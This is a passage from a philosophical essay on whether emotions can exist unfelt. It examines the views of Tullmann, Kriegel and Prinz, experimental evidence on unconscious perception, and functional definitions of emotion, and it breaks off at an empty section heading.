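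But two states can have the same effect for different reasons. A headache may go away because someone took an aspirin or because she slept. Similarly, an unconscious state that lacked the quality of felt fear could still make a person grip an armrest, but this would not show that the quality does nothing when fear is felt. Díaz also points out that if unconscious emotions affect behaviour much as conscious ones do, this is a reason to doubt that emotions produce their effects through feelings.

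Tullmann considers the objection that feelings can do their job only if they are conscious. Sizer thinks feelings help people connect an emotion with its cause, and LeDoux's earlier work suggests that consciousness lets people adjust their first reactions. A hiker who freezes at a coiled shape can step back carefully once he sees that it is a snake, or relax once he sees that it is a vine. Tullmann replies that unconscious processing might make this adjustment too. She draws on the philosopher David Rosenthal, who argues that mental states are often unconscious before they become conscious. A state could therefore have had its effects before the person became aware of it. This makes it reasonable to question whether consciousness is needed, but it does not show that an unconscious *feeling* was responsible, because the unconscious state might have been an appraisal.

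### Whether an unfelt feeling is a contradiction

To many people, "unfelt feeling" sounds like a contradiction. Tullmann avoids it by redefining "feeling". On her definition, a person has a feeling if they are in an active mental state that consists of or causes a bodily change, influences their thoughts or behaviour, and depends in the right way on a state of their brain. Consciousness is not part of this definition, so it allows for feelings that a person is unaware of.

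But the definition is too broad. A man's sudden memory that he left the oven on might quicken his pulse and make him turn back for home. The memory meets all of Tullmann's conditions, but few people would call the memory itself a feeling. The definition also leaves out what it is like to have a feeling, which is what made feelings seem important. Tullmann has shown that one can use "feeling" for something unconscious, but not that the experience of anger, or anything like it, can occur without being felt.

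Díaz thinks the idea of an unfelt feeling is contradictory if it is a claim about what emotions consist of. If a feeling is a conscious experience, he is right. But we can ask the question without the word "feeling". Anger and fear feel different, so some quality must distinguish the experience of one from the experience of the other. The question is whether that quality can exist when there is no experience.

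Rosenthal holds that a mental state can have a sensory quality without being conscious, because these are independent properties that each need their own explanation. When a woman brakes at a red light while lost in thought, her visual system must have distinguished red from green. On a view like Rosenthal's, her perception can have the quality that distinguishes red from green even if she is not conscious of it. The perception becomes conscious only when she becomes aware, in a suitable way, of having it. The hot, irritable quality of anger might likewise be present before the angry person is conscious of it.

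This is not contradictory. Whiting and Block would reject it because they think the quality of an experience is inseparable from consciousness, but they need to argue for that claim, not just point out that feelings are felt. Tullmann makes this complaint about Block, saying that if we can explain the quality of an emotion only by pointing to conscious examples, we exclude unconscious qualities from the start.

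The main difficulty for Rosenthal's approach is explaining what an unconscious quality is. The easiest way is to describe what the quality does, such as letting the woman tell red from green. But an opponent can reply that this describes how her brain sorts colours and leaves out what red looks like. The problem is worse for anger, because it is less clear what its irritable quality lets a person distinguish. If defenders of unfelt feelings mean only that some unconscious part of anger affects behaviour, Díaz can accept that and dispute only whether to call that part a feeling.

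Ordinary speakers may be less troubled by such phrases than philosophers are. Díaz cites studies in which most people accepted that there could be unfelt pains and emotions. But someone who accepts unfelt pain may be imagining a footballer who notices his injured ankle only after the match, and assuming that it hurt in the background all along. Researchers would have to rule out this interpretation before using the results as evidence for feelings that nobody experiences.

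### Identifying an emotion by how it would feel

The philosopher Tyler Burge avoids the contradiction in another way. He thinks that what pain feels like is essential to its being pain, but that a person can have a pain without feeling it at the time. As Díaz interprets him, an unfelt pain is still a pain because there is a way it would feel. Díaz compares this with sunburn. A burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, although the sun is not part of the burn. Similarly, a feeling could determine what kind of state someone is in without being present in that state.

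In *The Reduction of Conscious Emotion*, Kriegel (2008) asks what makes unconscious anger at one's mother anger rather than shame or disappointment, and what makes it an emotion rather than a memory or a perception. His answer for conscious anger is the way it feels. Unconscious anger does not feel like anything, so he says it is anger because of the way it would feel if it were conscious.

Kriegel finds this idea in how therapists think about their patients. Suppose a therapist concludes that a woman is unconsciously angry with her mother. If the therapy goes well, she will "get in touch" with her emotion, and it will then feel like anger. According to Kriegel, this is what the therapist has in mind when he calls her present state anger.

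Kriegel supports his view by arguing against two alternatives. One is that a state is anger because of its typical causes and effects. He replies that conscious and unconscious anger differ in both. Something makes conscious anger conscious, while something else may be keeping unconscious anger suppressed. Their effects must also differ, he argues, because otherwise consciousness would make no difference to what an emotion does. Psychotherapists expect repressed emotions to cause symptoms that conscious ones would not, as when long-unconscious anxiety causes panic attacks.

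These differences do not refute the alternative. Conscious and unconscious anger could differ in some of their causes and effects and still share the ones that distinguish anger from disappointment. For example, both might begin with an apparent insult and create an urge to retaliate, even if only conscious anger led the person to say "I'm angry with you."

The other alternative is that a state is anger because of what it represents. Anger at one's mother might represent her as angering, and disappointment might represent her as disappointing. Kriegel considers this more plausible and does not claim to refute it, but he argues that representation may itself depend on consciousness. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, thinks that an unconscious belief about rabbits is in itself just an event in the brain. It counts as a belief about rabbits, and not dolphins, because it would be about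 rabbits if it were conscious. If Searle is right, emotions still depend on consciousness even if they are explained by what they represent, and a world without consciousness would have no emotions. Someone who accepts Dretske's theory has no reason to accept this argument, because on that theory a state can represent something simply because its function is to indicate it.

Another problem is that how a state would feel seems to need an explanation. A lump of sugar would dissolve in water because of how its molecules are arranged now. Likewise, if the patient's state would feel like anger rather than disappointment, some present feature of the state presumably explains why. A critic can say that this feature makes the state anger, and that the feeling would only reveal it.

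Kriegel's view may also count too many states as emotions. Freud thought that repression could leave only the potential beginning of an affect, which would become anger if nothing stopped it. That beginning might also feel like anger if the person became conscious of it, yet Freud denied that it was an emotion. Kriegel therefore needs a way to distinguish existing anger from something that would turn into anger as it became conscious. Successful therapy does not provide one, because when Walter came to feel angry with his wife, he may have uncovered anger he already had or become angry with her for the first time.

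If Kriegel's view can meet these objections, it gives feeling theorists a way to accept unconscious emotions. It drops the feeling requirement, since a person could be angry without feeling anything, but keeps the weaker condition that every emotion must be a state that would feel a certain way if it were conscious. Díaz does not dispute that people could feel any of their emotions, only that this is what makes them emotions. He thinks we can explain what distinguishes anger from fear, and emotions from beliefs and desires, without mentioning how any of them feel.

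## Prinz on attention and when emotions become conscious

Kriegel identifies an unconscious emotion by how it would feel, whereas Prinz (2004), in *Gut Reactions*, identifies it by what it detects. Prinz also proposes that attention turns an unfelt emotion into a felt one.

### How a racing heart can represent danger

Prinz calls emotions "embodied appraisals", because on his view people can appraise a situation by perceiving changes in their own bodies, without making a judgement. Suppose a man sees a snake by his foot:

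1. His visual system represents the snake.
2. This sets off a pattern of bodily changes, including a racing heart and tense muscles. Evolution and learning have linked such sights to such changes, so he need not first judge that the snake is dangerous.
3. His brain perceives the pattern.
4. This perception is his fear, and it represents danger.

The last step needs explaining, because the state of the man's body, not the snake, directly causes the perception. Prinz distinguishes registering something from representing it. A state registers whatever reliably causes it, but it represents only what it has the function of detecting, an idea he takes from Dretske, or in Prinz's phrase, what it was "set up to be set off by". The man's fear registers his racing heart. But knowing about his heart would help him far less than knowing that he was in danger, which could save his life. Running away also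 makes sense as a response to danger but not to palpitations. Prinz concludes that fear has the function of detecting danger, which it does by registering bodily changes. People recognise dogs in a similarly indirect way, by their fur and barking, although what makes an animal a dog is its biology.

Other emotions represent other relations between a person and the world. Sadness, for example, represents the loss of something the person values. Prinz borrows these "core relational themes" from the psychologist Richard Lazarus, but Lazarus thought that people reach them by making judgements. Prinz instead compares an emotion to the beep of a car's radar detector, which indicates police radar although no part of the beep means "police". An emotion can also be mistaken, as when alcohol or music saddens someone who has lost nothing.

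Prinz adds that every emotion includes an inner command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", which makes the emotion positive or negative. He thinks this command is unconscious. If he is right, an emotion can be negative without feeling bad.

The theory works only if different emotions involve different bodily patterns. Prinz cites a 1990 study in which Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen had people make the facial expressions of six emotions. Heart rate rose more with anger, fear and sadness than with disgust, and the fingers warmed more with anger than with fear. These results give the theory some support, but Prinz acknowledges that the study leaves out emotions such as shame and jealousy, and that intense emotions might be harder to tell apart. He also allows that the brain can enter the right state without any change in the body, just as it can form a visual image when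 the eyes are closed. A creature would still need some way of representing a body, which matters for whether a machine could have emotions.

### From unconscious perception to unconscious emotion

Prinz's theory supports a short argument against the feeling requirement:

1. Emotions are perceptions of bodily changes.
2. Perceptions can be unconscious.
3. Therefore, emotions can be unconscious.

On this view, an emotion is a feeling only while it is conscious. Prinz therefore does not need to posit unfelt feelings, which Tullmann defends. He expects people to get used to the idea of unconscious emotion as they got used to unconscious vision, which once sounded just as strange.

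Prinz needs the second premise to hold for perceptions of the body, not just for sights and sounds. Someone who accepts the feeling requirement could grant that the brain perceives the body unconsciously but insist that the perception is fear only when it is conscious, just as water is ice only when it is frozen. Prinz replies that if the function of fear is to represent danger, and an unconscious state does this, researchers have good reason to call that state fear. His case depends on his account of what emotions are for as well as on the evidence about perception.

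According to Prinz, Clore argued in 1994 that emotions serve to alert people to things, and that an unconscious emotion would be as useless as a red flag waved in the dark. Prinz replies that Clore himself accepts that people can be unaware of what caused their emotions. Clore therefore counts some states as emotions even though they fail to alert people to their causes. Prinz also sees no reason why an unconscious state could not direct a person's attention to something, just as a light switch can work even if nobody sees it.

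Prinz also offers some direct evidence. In a 1993 study, Arnoud Arntz gave women with a phobia of spiders either a placebo or a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, then had them try a series of tasks that brought them closer and closer to spiders. The women who took the drug completed fewer tasks, but both groups reported the same amount of fear. This is weak evidence for unfelt fear, because all the women presumably felt some fear. At most, the drug increased their fear without their feeling the increase. In a 2002 study, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna showed people sad faces too briefly for them to see. These people chose upbeat music more often, although they reported no change in mood. As in the drink experiments, the faces could have brought the idea of sadness to mind without making anyone sad.

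### Three levels of perception

Prinz's account of consciousness starts from vision, which scientists understand better than emotion. He divides visual processing into three levels, following the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who built on the work of the vision scientist David Marr. He proposes that the brain perceives the body in a similar way.

| Level | In vision | In perception of the body |
|---|---|---|
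| Low | Detects separate edges and patches of colour | Detects separate changes, such as a faster heartbeat or a tense muscle |
| Intermediate | Combines them into whole objects seen from a particular position | Combines them into an overall pattern, such as the pattern of someone freezing |
| High | Recognises an object as the same from any position | Recognises different patterns, such as freezing and fleeing, as fear |

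Jackendoff noticed that visual experience matches the intermediate level. When people look at a chair, they see a whole object from a particular angle, not a scatter of edges. In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Prinz says the high level discards the details of viewpoint that the intermediate level preserves. As further evidence, some patients with damage to high-level areas can copy a drawing accurately but cannot tell what it shows, which suggests that they still experience the shapes.

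Activity at the intermediate level is not enough for consciousness. People with neglect, a condition caused by certain kinds of brain damage, seem not to experience things on their left, yet they sometimes show signs of having recognised them. If so, information about those things must have passed through the intermediate level to reach the high one. Since the damage affects areas involved in attention, Prinz concludes that consciousness also requires attention. He also cites experiments in which Arien Mack and Irvin Rock gave people with healthy brains a demanding visual task and briefly showed an unexpected object in the middle of their view. Half of the participants did not notice it.

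Prinz holds that a perception is conscious when it is an attended intermediate-level representation, or AIR. He uses "attention" to mean the process that lets information flow from perceptual areas to working memory, which holds information briefly for reasoning or deciding what to say. A frightened man feels his fear when his brain represents the overall pattern of changes in his body and attention makes that representation available to working memory.

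The evidence that this also holds for emotion is thinner, as Prinz acknowledges. He points to patients who hardly speak or act after damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region he associates with the intermediate level. One who recovered said she had felt that "nothing mattered". But damage at that level should destroy the perception of the bodily pattern, and so the emotion. These cases may help locate emotions in the brain, but they are not evidence that anyone has an emotion without feeling it.

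Prinz's evidence for the role of attention comes mostly from everyday experience. He suggests trying a long multiplication the next time you are angry to see whether the experience of anger fades. It may well fade, but perhaps because the calculation has made you less angry, rather than because you are still angry without experiencing it.

### A frightened passenger whose attention is elsewhere

Prinz's main example is a passenger with a fear of flying. As the plane takes off, her heart races and she clutches the armrests. Her friend starts telling a silly story, and for a moment she is absorbed and amused. Then she remembers where she is, the terror returns, and she notices that she has been gripping the armrests just as hard throughout.

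Prinz thinks it reasonable to say that her fear continued during the story but was unconscious. On his theory, her brain went on perceiving the pattern of changes in her body, but the perception was not conscious because her attention was on the story. For those few moments, her fear did not feel like anything to her. Philosophers who think Goldie's driver feels fear without noticing it would say instead that she went on feeling afraid but did not reflect on it.

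We can't easily tell which description is right from what she does or says, because on either one she would keep hold of the armrests and could say afterwards that she had forgotten her fear. The answer depends on whether people can experience something they are not attending to, as Block thinks they may when a drill is running outside the window. Prinz answers that nobody could confirm such an experience, because a person who says she had been hearing the drill all along might be misremembering. He thinks people can report any experience they have if they try, barring brain damage or a similar obstacle.

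Alternatively, her fear may have stopped while she listened. Her grip shows that her muscles were still tense, but Prinz identifies fear with the brain's perception of bodily changes, not with the changes themselves. He therefore has to assume that her brain kept perceiving these changes. That is plausible, since the brain constantly monitors the body, but her grip alone does not establish it.

Prinz's theory has more difficulty with people who look for a feeling and find none. The students in the drink experiments and the women with the spider phobia were asked how they felt. If attention makes an emotion conscious, asking people about their feelings should make them feel any emotion they still have. Prinz could say that their attention did not reach the right representation, or that the representation was too weak for attention to select. But he would need a reason to think so other than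 the missing feeling.

On Prinz's theory, the man at the sink may be angry but feel nothing before his wife speaks, because he is attending to the plates. Once he turns his attention to himself, he should begin to feel the heat in his face and the tightness in his jaw. If he still sincerely says that he is not angry, the most likely explanation on this theory is that he feels the anger but does not recognise it, because of a failure at the high level, where the brain identifies a bodily pattern as anger. Prinz explains alexithymia in the same way.

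### Doubts about unconscious perception

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that people ever perceive anything unconsciously. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, he and Block work with Burge's view that a state must meet two conditions to be a perception. It must represent how particular things are arranged in the world, and it must belong to the person, not merely to part of their visual system. Burge thinks that an unconscious state can meet both conditions.

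Phillips thinks the usual evidence for unconscious perception faces a dilemma. Someone who denies seeing a faint picture may have seen it dimly and been cautious about saying so, in which case she perceived it consciously. But if she really had no experience of the picture, her response may have come from a part of her visual system, and then she did not perceive it. In *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016), Phillips questions two studies of neglect patients that Block had called "dramatic evidence" for unconscious seeing. Prinz also relies on such patients. If they dimly see what is on their left, they are not good evidence for unconscious perception, or for the claim that their perceptions are unconscious because they lack attention.

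Phillips also suggests, in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, that whatever makes a state a genuine perception may be enough to make it conscious. If so, Prinz's claim that emotions are perceptions would imply that every emotion is conscious, contrary to his conclusion. In a later article, Phillips argues that researchers should assume by default that all perception is conscious.

Prinz can respond in two ways. He can point out that the passenger's fear affects much more than one part of her brain, since it changes her posture, her heart rate and what she wants to do. That makes it easier to attribute to her than a reflex of the eye would be. He can also stop insisting on the word "perception". In *Does unconscious perception really exist?* (2017), Peters, Kentridge, Phillips and Block trace much of their disagreement to what the terms mean. Prinz needs an unconscious state that detects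 danger through the body, and such a state might exist even if it did not meet Phillips's standard for perception.

### Attention to words that nobody sees

A different kind of evidence challenges Prinz's claim that attending to an intermediate-level representation always makes it conscious. In several experiments, people's goals changed how they responded to words or numbers they had not consciously seen. In 2007, for instance, Doris Eckstein and Walter Perrig asked people to judge either whether a visible word was pleasant or whether it named something living. People answered faster when a hidden word shown just beforehand matched the visible word in the respect they were judging. This held even when the task changed every 16 trials. People seemed to be attending to features of words they were not aware of seeing.

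In a master's thesis at Georgia State University, *A Test of Prinz's AIR Theory*, Stenson (2012) set out to show that such hidden words also reach the intermediate level. Forty-two people took part. On each trial, a word appeared for 35 milliseconds between two masks, followed by a second word that participants could see clearly. In one task they said whether the visible word was in capitals, and in the other whether it was negative, like "cancer", or neutral, like "silk". Each person completed 480 trials of each task, with the same word pairs in both, while Stenson recorded their brains' electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the 37 people whose responses she analysed.

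| Task | Hidden word in same case | Hidden word in different case | Hidden word equally negative or neutral | Hidden word differed in this respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging capitals | 516 | 539 | 528 | 527 |
| Judging negativity | 736 | 732 | 732 | 737 |

Only the difference between 516 and 539 was significant. A hidden word in the same case helped people who were judging case, but a hidden word with a similar emotional tone did not help people who were judging tone. The EEG results supported Stenson's hypothesis better. A brain response linked to the visual form of words changed with case only when people were judging case, and a later response over the front of the brain changed with emotional tone only when they were judging tone. Stenson concludes that people attended to the hidden words and represented them at the intermediate level without becoming conscious of them.

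Stenson also reports Prinz's reply to earlier experiments of this kind, from a draft of his next book. He argued that the experiments often show only orienting, in which the eyes and visual system focus on a place, and that attention takes time. By his estimate, the brain needs about 110 to 125 milliseconds to form an intermediate-level representation, and a mask wipes out the image before attention can act on it. Stenson finds this ad hoc. She adds that low-level edge detection could explain the effect of capitals but not of a word's meaning. This is a good reply, although the effect of meaning appeared only in the EEG and not in the response to word meaning that earlier research had led her to expect.

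The study has a more basic limitation as a test of Prinz's theory of emotion. The theory says that fear becomes conscious when a person attends to a representation of their own body, but Stenson's participants were attending to words. Response times and EEG do not show that the hidden word "cancer" changed anyone's heartbeat, or that anyone's brain registered such a change. If Stenson's interpretation is right, she has a counterexample to Prinz's general theory of consciousness, and he could no longer use that theory to explain felt emotion, but she has not found an emotion that someone attended to and did not feel.

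Stenson also complains that Prinz defines attention too vaguely for his claim to be tested. In *The Conscious Brain* (2012), as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Prinz uses "attention" for whatever process makes a representation available to working memory. On that definition, a hidden word can influence a task without having been attended, so a critic would have to show that the word was available to working memory. Prinz also proposes a physical mark of attention in the book. According to Closer to Truth's *Prinz's Neurofunctionalism*, he now thinks that the change in the flow of information depends on neurons firing in synchrony, a mechanism he had left for others to discover in 2004. If researchers can measure synchrony in the areas that represent the body, they could check whether it disappears when a frightened passenger listens to a story, but they would still need a way to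 tell whether her feeling had gone too.

### Whether the bodily state represents danger

Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, objects that Prinz has the order of events wrong. A racing heart is useful because it prepares the body to escape. But on Prinz's theory the heart races before fear occurs, and fear is the state that represents danger, so a person would be preparing for danger before anything in them represented it. Pineda also points out that natural selection favours a trait for its effects. This suggests that fear evolved because it prepares the body to escape, yet Prinz says the preparation causes the fear.

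Prinz can answer the first point by saying that the sight of a snake is enough to trigger the changes, and that a creature can respond usefully to snakes without representing them as dangerous. He can also say that fear is useful once the body has begun to freeze or flee, because perceiving this pattern helps the man decide whether to continue. This is reasonable, but it gives fear a smaller role than Prinz sometimes suggests, since the body's first response to the snake no longer depends on fear. Pineda reports that Prinz has since become inclined to regard fear as a non-basic emotion. As Pineda says, this does not help, because the same problem arises for any emotion that evolved in the way Prinz describes.

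Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, doubts that the state Prinz describes is a perception. He uses Burge's distinction between perceiving something and merely registering it, as some bacteria register light when they move away from it. Perception does more than register, since a person sees a plate as round from many angles even though its image in the eye changes shape. Herzberg argues that Prinz has not shown that emotions do anything like this.

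Prinz's high level might supply what is missing, since freezing and fleeing count as the same emotion at that level despite their different bodily patterns. But his main evidence for that level is that people recognise both as fear, and Herzberg could say that they do so by applying the concept of fear to what they feel. Whiting (2012), in *Are Emotions Perceptual Experiences of Value?*, also rejects perceptual theories, because he can find no sense through which people could perceive value when they have an emotion.

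Herzberg also objects that danger is a relation between a person and something in the world, and that nobody can perceive a relation without perceiving at least one of the things related. Perceiving a racing heart does not involve perceiving the snake, and often does not involve perceiving oneself as under threat. Prinz accepts that an emotion does not by itself represent the particular thing it is about. When a man grieves for a child, one state represents the child's death and another, his sadness, represents a loss. Prinz can appeal again to the radar detector, whose beep has no part that stands for the police. Herzberg replies that such a signal may only be reliably caused by something, which is not enough to count as perceiving it.

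These objections damage Prinz's account of how emotions represent the world more than his claim that emotions can be unconscious. If Pineda is right, an earlier appraisal represents the danger, and that appraisal may be unconscious too. If Herzberg is right, fear may be more like a bacterium registering light than a person seeing a snake, and registering something seems to require consciousness even less than perceiving it does.

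## Defining emotions without mentioning feeling

Anyone who believes that people can be angry without feeling it has to explain what makes that state an emotion, and what makes it anger rather than disappointment. Kriegel answers both questions by appealing to how the state would feel if it were conscious. Scarantino and Prinz try to answer them without mentioning feeling, Scarantino by appealing to motive states and Prinz to embodied appraisals. Other researchers have tried to do so by appealing to causes and effects, attitudes or attention.

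### What alien scientists would discover

In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler imagine aliens who are good scientists but have no concept of conscious experience, and who come to Earth to explain how people and animals behave. The aliens can explain a knee-jerk by connecting a tap with a kick, but most behaviour is more complicated. An animal may hide, freeze or run from a predator, react in the same ways to a smell or a sound, and stay on edge after the danger has gone.

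To explain this, the aliens would have to assume that the animal has internal states, each of which can have many different causes and lead to many different actions. Adolphs and Andler think that one group of these states would roughly match what people call emotions, even if the aliens did not divide it into fear, anger and sadness. They conclude that emotions are functional states, defined by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of.

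The thought experiment shows at most that scientists could discover emotions without the concept of feeling. The creatures they studied might still feel every emotion they had. Adolphs and Andler accept this. They set feelings aside because researchers have no agreed way to measure them in animals and infants, and they leave open whether some organisms always feel their emotions and others never do. They call their proposal a method, not a definition, although Adolphs's *How should neuroscience study emotions?* offers "a functional definition of emotion states".

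Between them, the two articles list these features of emotions:

- **Intensity.** An emotion can be weak or strong, and a stronger one may lead to different behaviour, as when an animal stops hiding from an approaching predator and runs.
- **Valence.** It is positive or negative.
- **Appraisal.** It involves an evaluation of whatever sets it off.
- **Persistence.** It outlasts the event that caused it, usually by seconds or minutes.
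- **Flexibility.** Many events can cause it, most of them through learning, and it can cause many responses.
- **Coordination.** It affects the whole organism, including the body, attention and behaviour.
- **Priority.** It tends to interrupt other activities, and overriding it takes effort.
- **Communication.** Its expressions can show others what the animal is likely to do.

An emotion needs most of these features but not all. Adolphs and Andler suggest that the most revealing feature may be "semiflexibility", meaning that emotions allow more varied behaviour than reflexes do but less than deliberate planning does.

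They say less about what distinguishes fear from other emotions. Their general answer is that each emotion has its own function, such as escaping predators for fear and avoiding poisons for disgust. In practice, researchers have to look at more than one piece of behaviour. Adolphs points out that a hissing cat may be afraid or angry, and that an experimenter could find out which by seeing how it reacts to other things. Similarly, the man banging plates at the sink might be angry or only in a hurry. If an apology from his wife calmed him down, anger would be the better explanation.

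Adolphs and Andler compiled this list by looking for what clear examples of emotion have in common, and people may have learned to recognise those examples partly by how they feel. The aliens would therefore not arrive at the list quite as the thought experiment suggests. Scarantino, commenting on their article, calls the listed features platitudes of everyday psychology. Adolphs and Andler reply that science has to start somewhere and can revise the list later. This is reasonable, since a concept need not stay tied to the examples it was first based on.

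Scarantino also objects to the role Adolphs and Andler give to history. They hold that what a state is for depends on its past. A laboratory rat gains nothing by freezing at a tone, but they can call its state fear because states of that kind once protected rats in the wild. They therefore deny that an exact copy of a person, created a moment ago, would have emotions. Scarantino objects that the copy would behave just like the person, and the aliens judge by behaviour. Adolphs and Andler reply that without a history nobody could distinguish a properly working emotion from a malfunction, and that the copy would acquire a history as soon as it interacted with the world. Their reply explains why biologists care about the past, but not why the aliens should treat the copy differently from the person.

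### Emotions as attitudes to what is relevant

Díaz compares emotions with beliefs and desires. A woman can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or be afraid that it will rain. If she believes it, she regards it as true, and if she wants it, she regards it as a goal. Díaz proposes that if she has an emotion about it, she regards it as relevant to her desires and other motivations. This explains why the same basketball game can delight one person, upset another, and stir no emotion in someone who doesn't care who wins.

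Díaz adapts this idea from Deonna and Teroni, who think each type of emotion is a different attitude. On their view, to be angry about something is to regard it as an offence, and to be sad about it is to regard it as a loss. In *Emotions as Attitudes* they explain these attitudes in terms of felt readiness to act. Díaz drops the condition that the attitude be felt. He also replaces the separate attitudes with a single one, to say what all emotions have in common.

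Díaz then distinguishes emotions by what they are about and which motivations they depend on. Fear is about something uncertain, whereas sadness is about something certain. A man whose dog is missing fears that she is dead, and becomes sad if he finds out that she is. Both emotions depend on his wish for her to be alive. People admire things outside themselves but are proud of things connected with themselves. Disgust may depend on a concern for health, and outrage on a desire for justice.

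These distinctions need refining. Hope is also about what may happen, so Díaz has to add that fear concerns things that would frustrate a person's wishes. A patient can also dread an operation she knows she will have, although Díaz could say she is afraid of how it may go. Arnold and later appraisal theorists have already proposed many such refinements without mentioning feeling.

Regarding something as relevant is harder to define. Suppose a woman reads that a rail strike will keep her from a party she wanted to attend. She believes that the strike is relevant to her wishes but has no emotion about it. Díaz can answer that relevance is part of *what* she believes, not of the attitude she takes, just as someone can imagine that a rumour is true without believing it. But he then has to explain what the emotional attitude adds to her belief. If it adds a feeling of urgency, his definition relies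 on feeling after all. If it changes her attention, body and behaviour, he needs something like Adolphs and Andler's list.

### How an unfelt emotion can be about something

A woman who is consciously afraid of a dog watches it and wants to get away from it, so her fear is plainly about the dog. If she neither notices the dog nor feels afraid, it is less clear what connects her faster heartbeat and tense muscles with it. Prinz says that an emotion is about whatever caused it. The philosopher Lemaire, in *The Intentionality of emotions and the possibility of unconscious emotions*, finds this inadequate, because a shared cause would not explain why the parts of an emotion fit together as a response to one thing. He looks for the connection in attention, which he divides into salience and focus:

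1. The woman's visual system represents the dog.
2. Brain areas that include the amygdala make a first assessment of it.
3. These areas cause her visual system to process the dog in more detail, which makes it salient.
4. Usually, this helps to turn her attention to the dog. Her attention is then focused on it, and she becomes conscious of it.

Lemaire argues that the third step can happen without the fourth. He cites a 2002 study in which Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues tested a patient with neglect, who was unaware of some of the faces they showed him. The patient's visual areas still processed emotional faces more thoroughly. The year before, the researchers had found a similar effect in healthy people who were concentrating on something else. Lemaire concludes that an unfelt emotion is about whatever it makes salient.

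The experiments show that the brain can give extra processing to something a person is unaware of, but not that the patient was afraid or angry. For evidence that unfelt emotions exist, Lemaire relies partly on the drink experiments. Salience also cannot distinguish fear from anger, since a growling dog may be equally salient to a frightened person and an angry one, so Lemaire needs the other parts of an emotion too. He regards emotions as a natural kind like a species, whose members share most of a cluster of properties that occur together for causal reasons, though no single property need define the kind.

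Displaced anger seems to be a counterexample to Lemaire's account. An employee whose boss has criticised her may snap at the first colleague who asks how the meeting went. Her anger is at the colleague, but the boss caused it. Lemaire replies that she has two emotions, and that the first, about the criticism, makes her quicker to become angry about the question. Boredom is another difficulty, because a boring play seems to drive attention away. Lemaire answers that a play bores people only while something keeps their attention on it.

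### Hunger, reflexes, thermostats and calm preferences

Adolphs and Andler use hunger to argue against starting from feelings. Hunger and pain feel good or bad and move people to act, much as emotions do, so someone who defines emotions by their feelings must say what makes the feeling of fear emotional and the feeling of hunger not. But hunger also has most of the features on Adolphs and Andler's list. It varies in strength, it lasts, it is unpleasant, and it can lead a person to cook, shop or steal. They could reply that hunger does not begin with the appraisal of an event. They also say that an emotion takes over when a person's usual behavior is inadequate for a new challenge, whereas hunger normally builds up slowly. That distinction works less well for sudden pain, which interrupts people as effectively as fear does.

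Díaz can deal with hunger more easily. A hungry man regards eating as a goal, so his hunger is a desire. His delight at seeing a loaf of bread is an emotion, because he regards the bread as relevant to that goal. On Lemaire's account, hunger by itself is not an emotion either, since an emotion has to start with assessing an object. But once the man sees the bread, it becomes salient, his mouth waters and he wants to reach for it. Lemaire may have to count this reaction as an emotion even if the man is not delighted.

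All three accounts exclude the knee-jerk reflex, because it has one kind of cause and one kind of effect, does not depend on what the person wants, and involves no assessment of an object. A thermostat that turns on the heating in a cold room fails Adolphs and Andler's test for the same reason as the reflex, and it has no extra processing that could make anything salient. The thermostat is harder for Díaz to exclude, because someone might say that the cold is relevant to its goal of keeping the room at twenty degrees. He can reply that a thermostat does not want anything, but this reply relies on a theory of desire that he does not supply.

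A strong but calm preference is a better test than either. A woman might always have wanted to be buried in her home village without ever getting worked up about it. Her preference is strong and could influence many of her decisions, but it does not take over her attention or affect her body, so Adolphs and Andler need not call it an emotion. For Díaz it is a desire, and the woman would have an emotion only about something that affected that desire, such as news that the churchyard was full.

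Lemaire notes that the brain areas that assess things in emotion also help people make ordinary decisions and judgements of preference. This is one reason he identifies an emotion with the wider response rather than with the assessment. Some of his evidence does not meet that standard. He cites a 1988 study by John Marshall and Peter Halligan, which found that someone who was unaware of the flames in a picture of a house because of brain damage could still prefer a picture of a house that was not burning. Lemaire suggests that this preference may be the motivational part of an emotion. But people can calmly prefer a house that is not on fire, so the preference alone is weak evidence of an emotion.

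### The objection that only feeling makes a response emotional

According to Díaz, the philosopher Sarah Arnaud has argued that only feeling can separate emotional actions, judgements and bodily reactions from unemotional ones. A man's heart pounds whether he is running from a bull or for a bus. A judge and a victim may both conclude that a defendant did wrong, though only the victim is angry. The natural explanation is a difference in what they feel.

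Díaz would say that the victim and the judge differ in their attitudes. The victim regards the crime as relevant to something she cares about, while the judge may merely believe that it happened and was wrong. Adolphs and Andler can point to further causes and effects. The man who ran from the bull may jump at noises for the next few minutes and avoid the field the following week, whereas the man who caught his bus sits down and reads.

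They can also ask what makes a feeling emotional. Kriegel answers that emotional experience includes much more than bodily sensations. Grief includes an experience of loss, and indignation includes an experience of injustice and an urge to put it right. He suggests that frustration and indignation might feel the same in the body and differ only in whether the person experiences a failure or an injustice. If so, someone who defines emotions by their feelings can still tell the two apart. But a person might also represent loss or injustice unconsciously, in which case Díaz can use the same differences to distinguish unfelt emotions.

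In *A Science of Emotion without Feelings*, Adolphs considers the related worry that the word "emotion" may have nothing left to name except the feeling, since researchers can explain much emotional behaviour with models of reward, motivation and decision-making. Adolphs replies that an emotion is more than a collection of these processes because it coordinates them to meet a particular kind of challenge. This is convincing for fear, but less so for the awe people feel when listening to music. Adolphs and Andler admit that such awe may lack many of the features on their list, and they are inclined to say that it may not be an emotion. Anyone who considers awe an obvious example of an emotion will see this as a serious drawback of leaving feelings out of the definition.

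Even a successful definition of an emotion that doesn't mention feeling would not refute the claim that emotions must be felt. We can define a triangle by its three sides without mentioning its angles, yet the angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, researchers might define fear by its causes and effects and later discover that everyone who has it feels it. But if such a definition succeeds, defenders of the claim can no longer argue that only a feeling could make a state fear.

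### Why feelings may come too late

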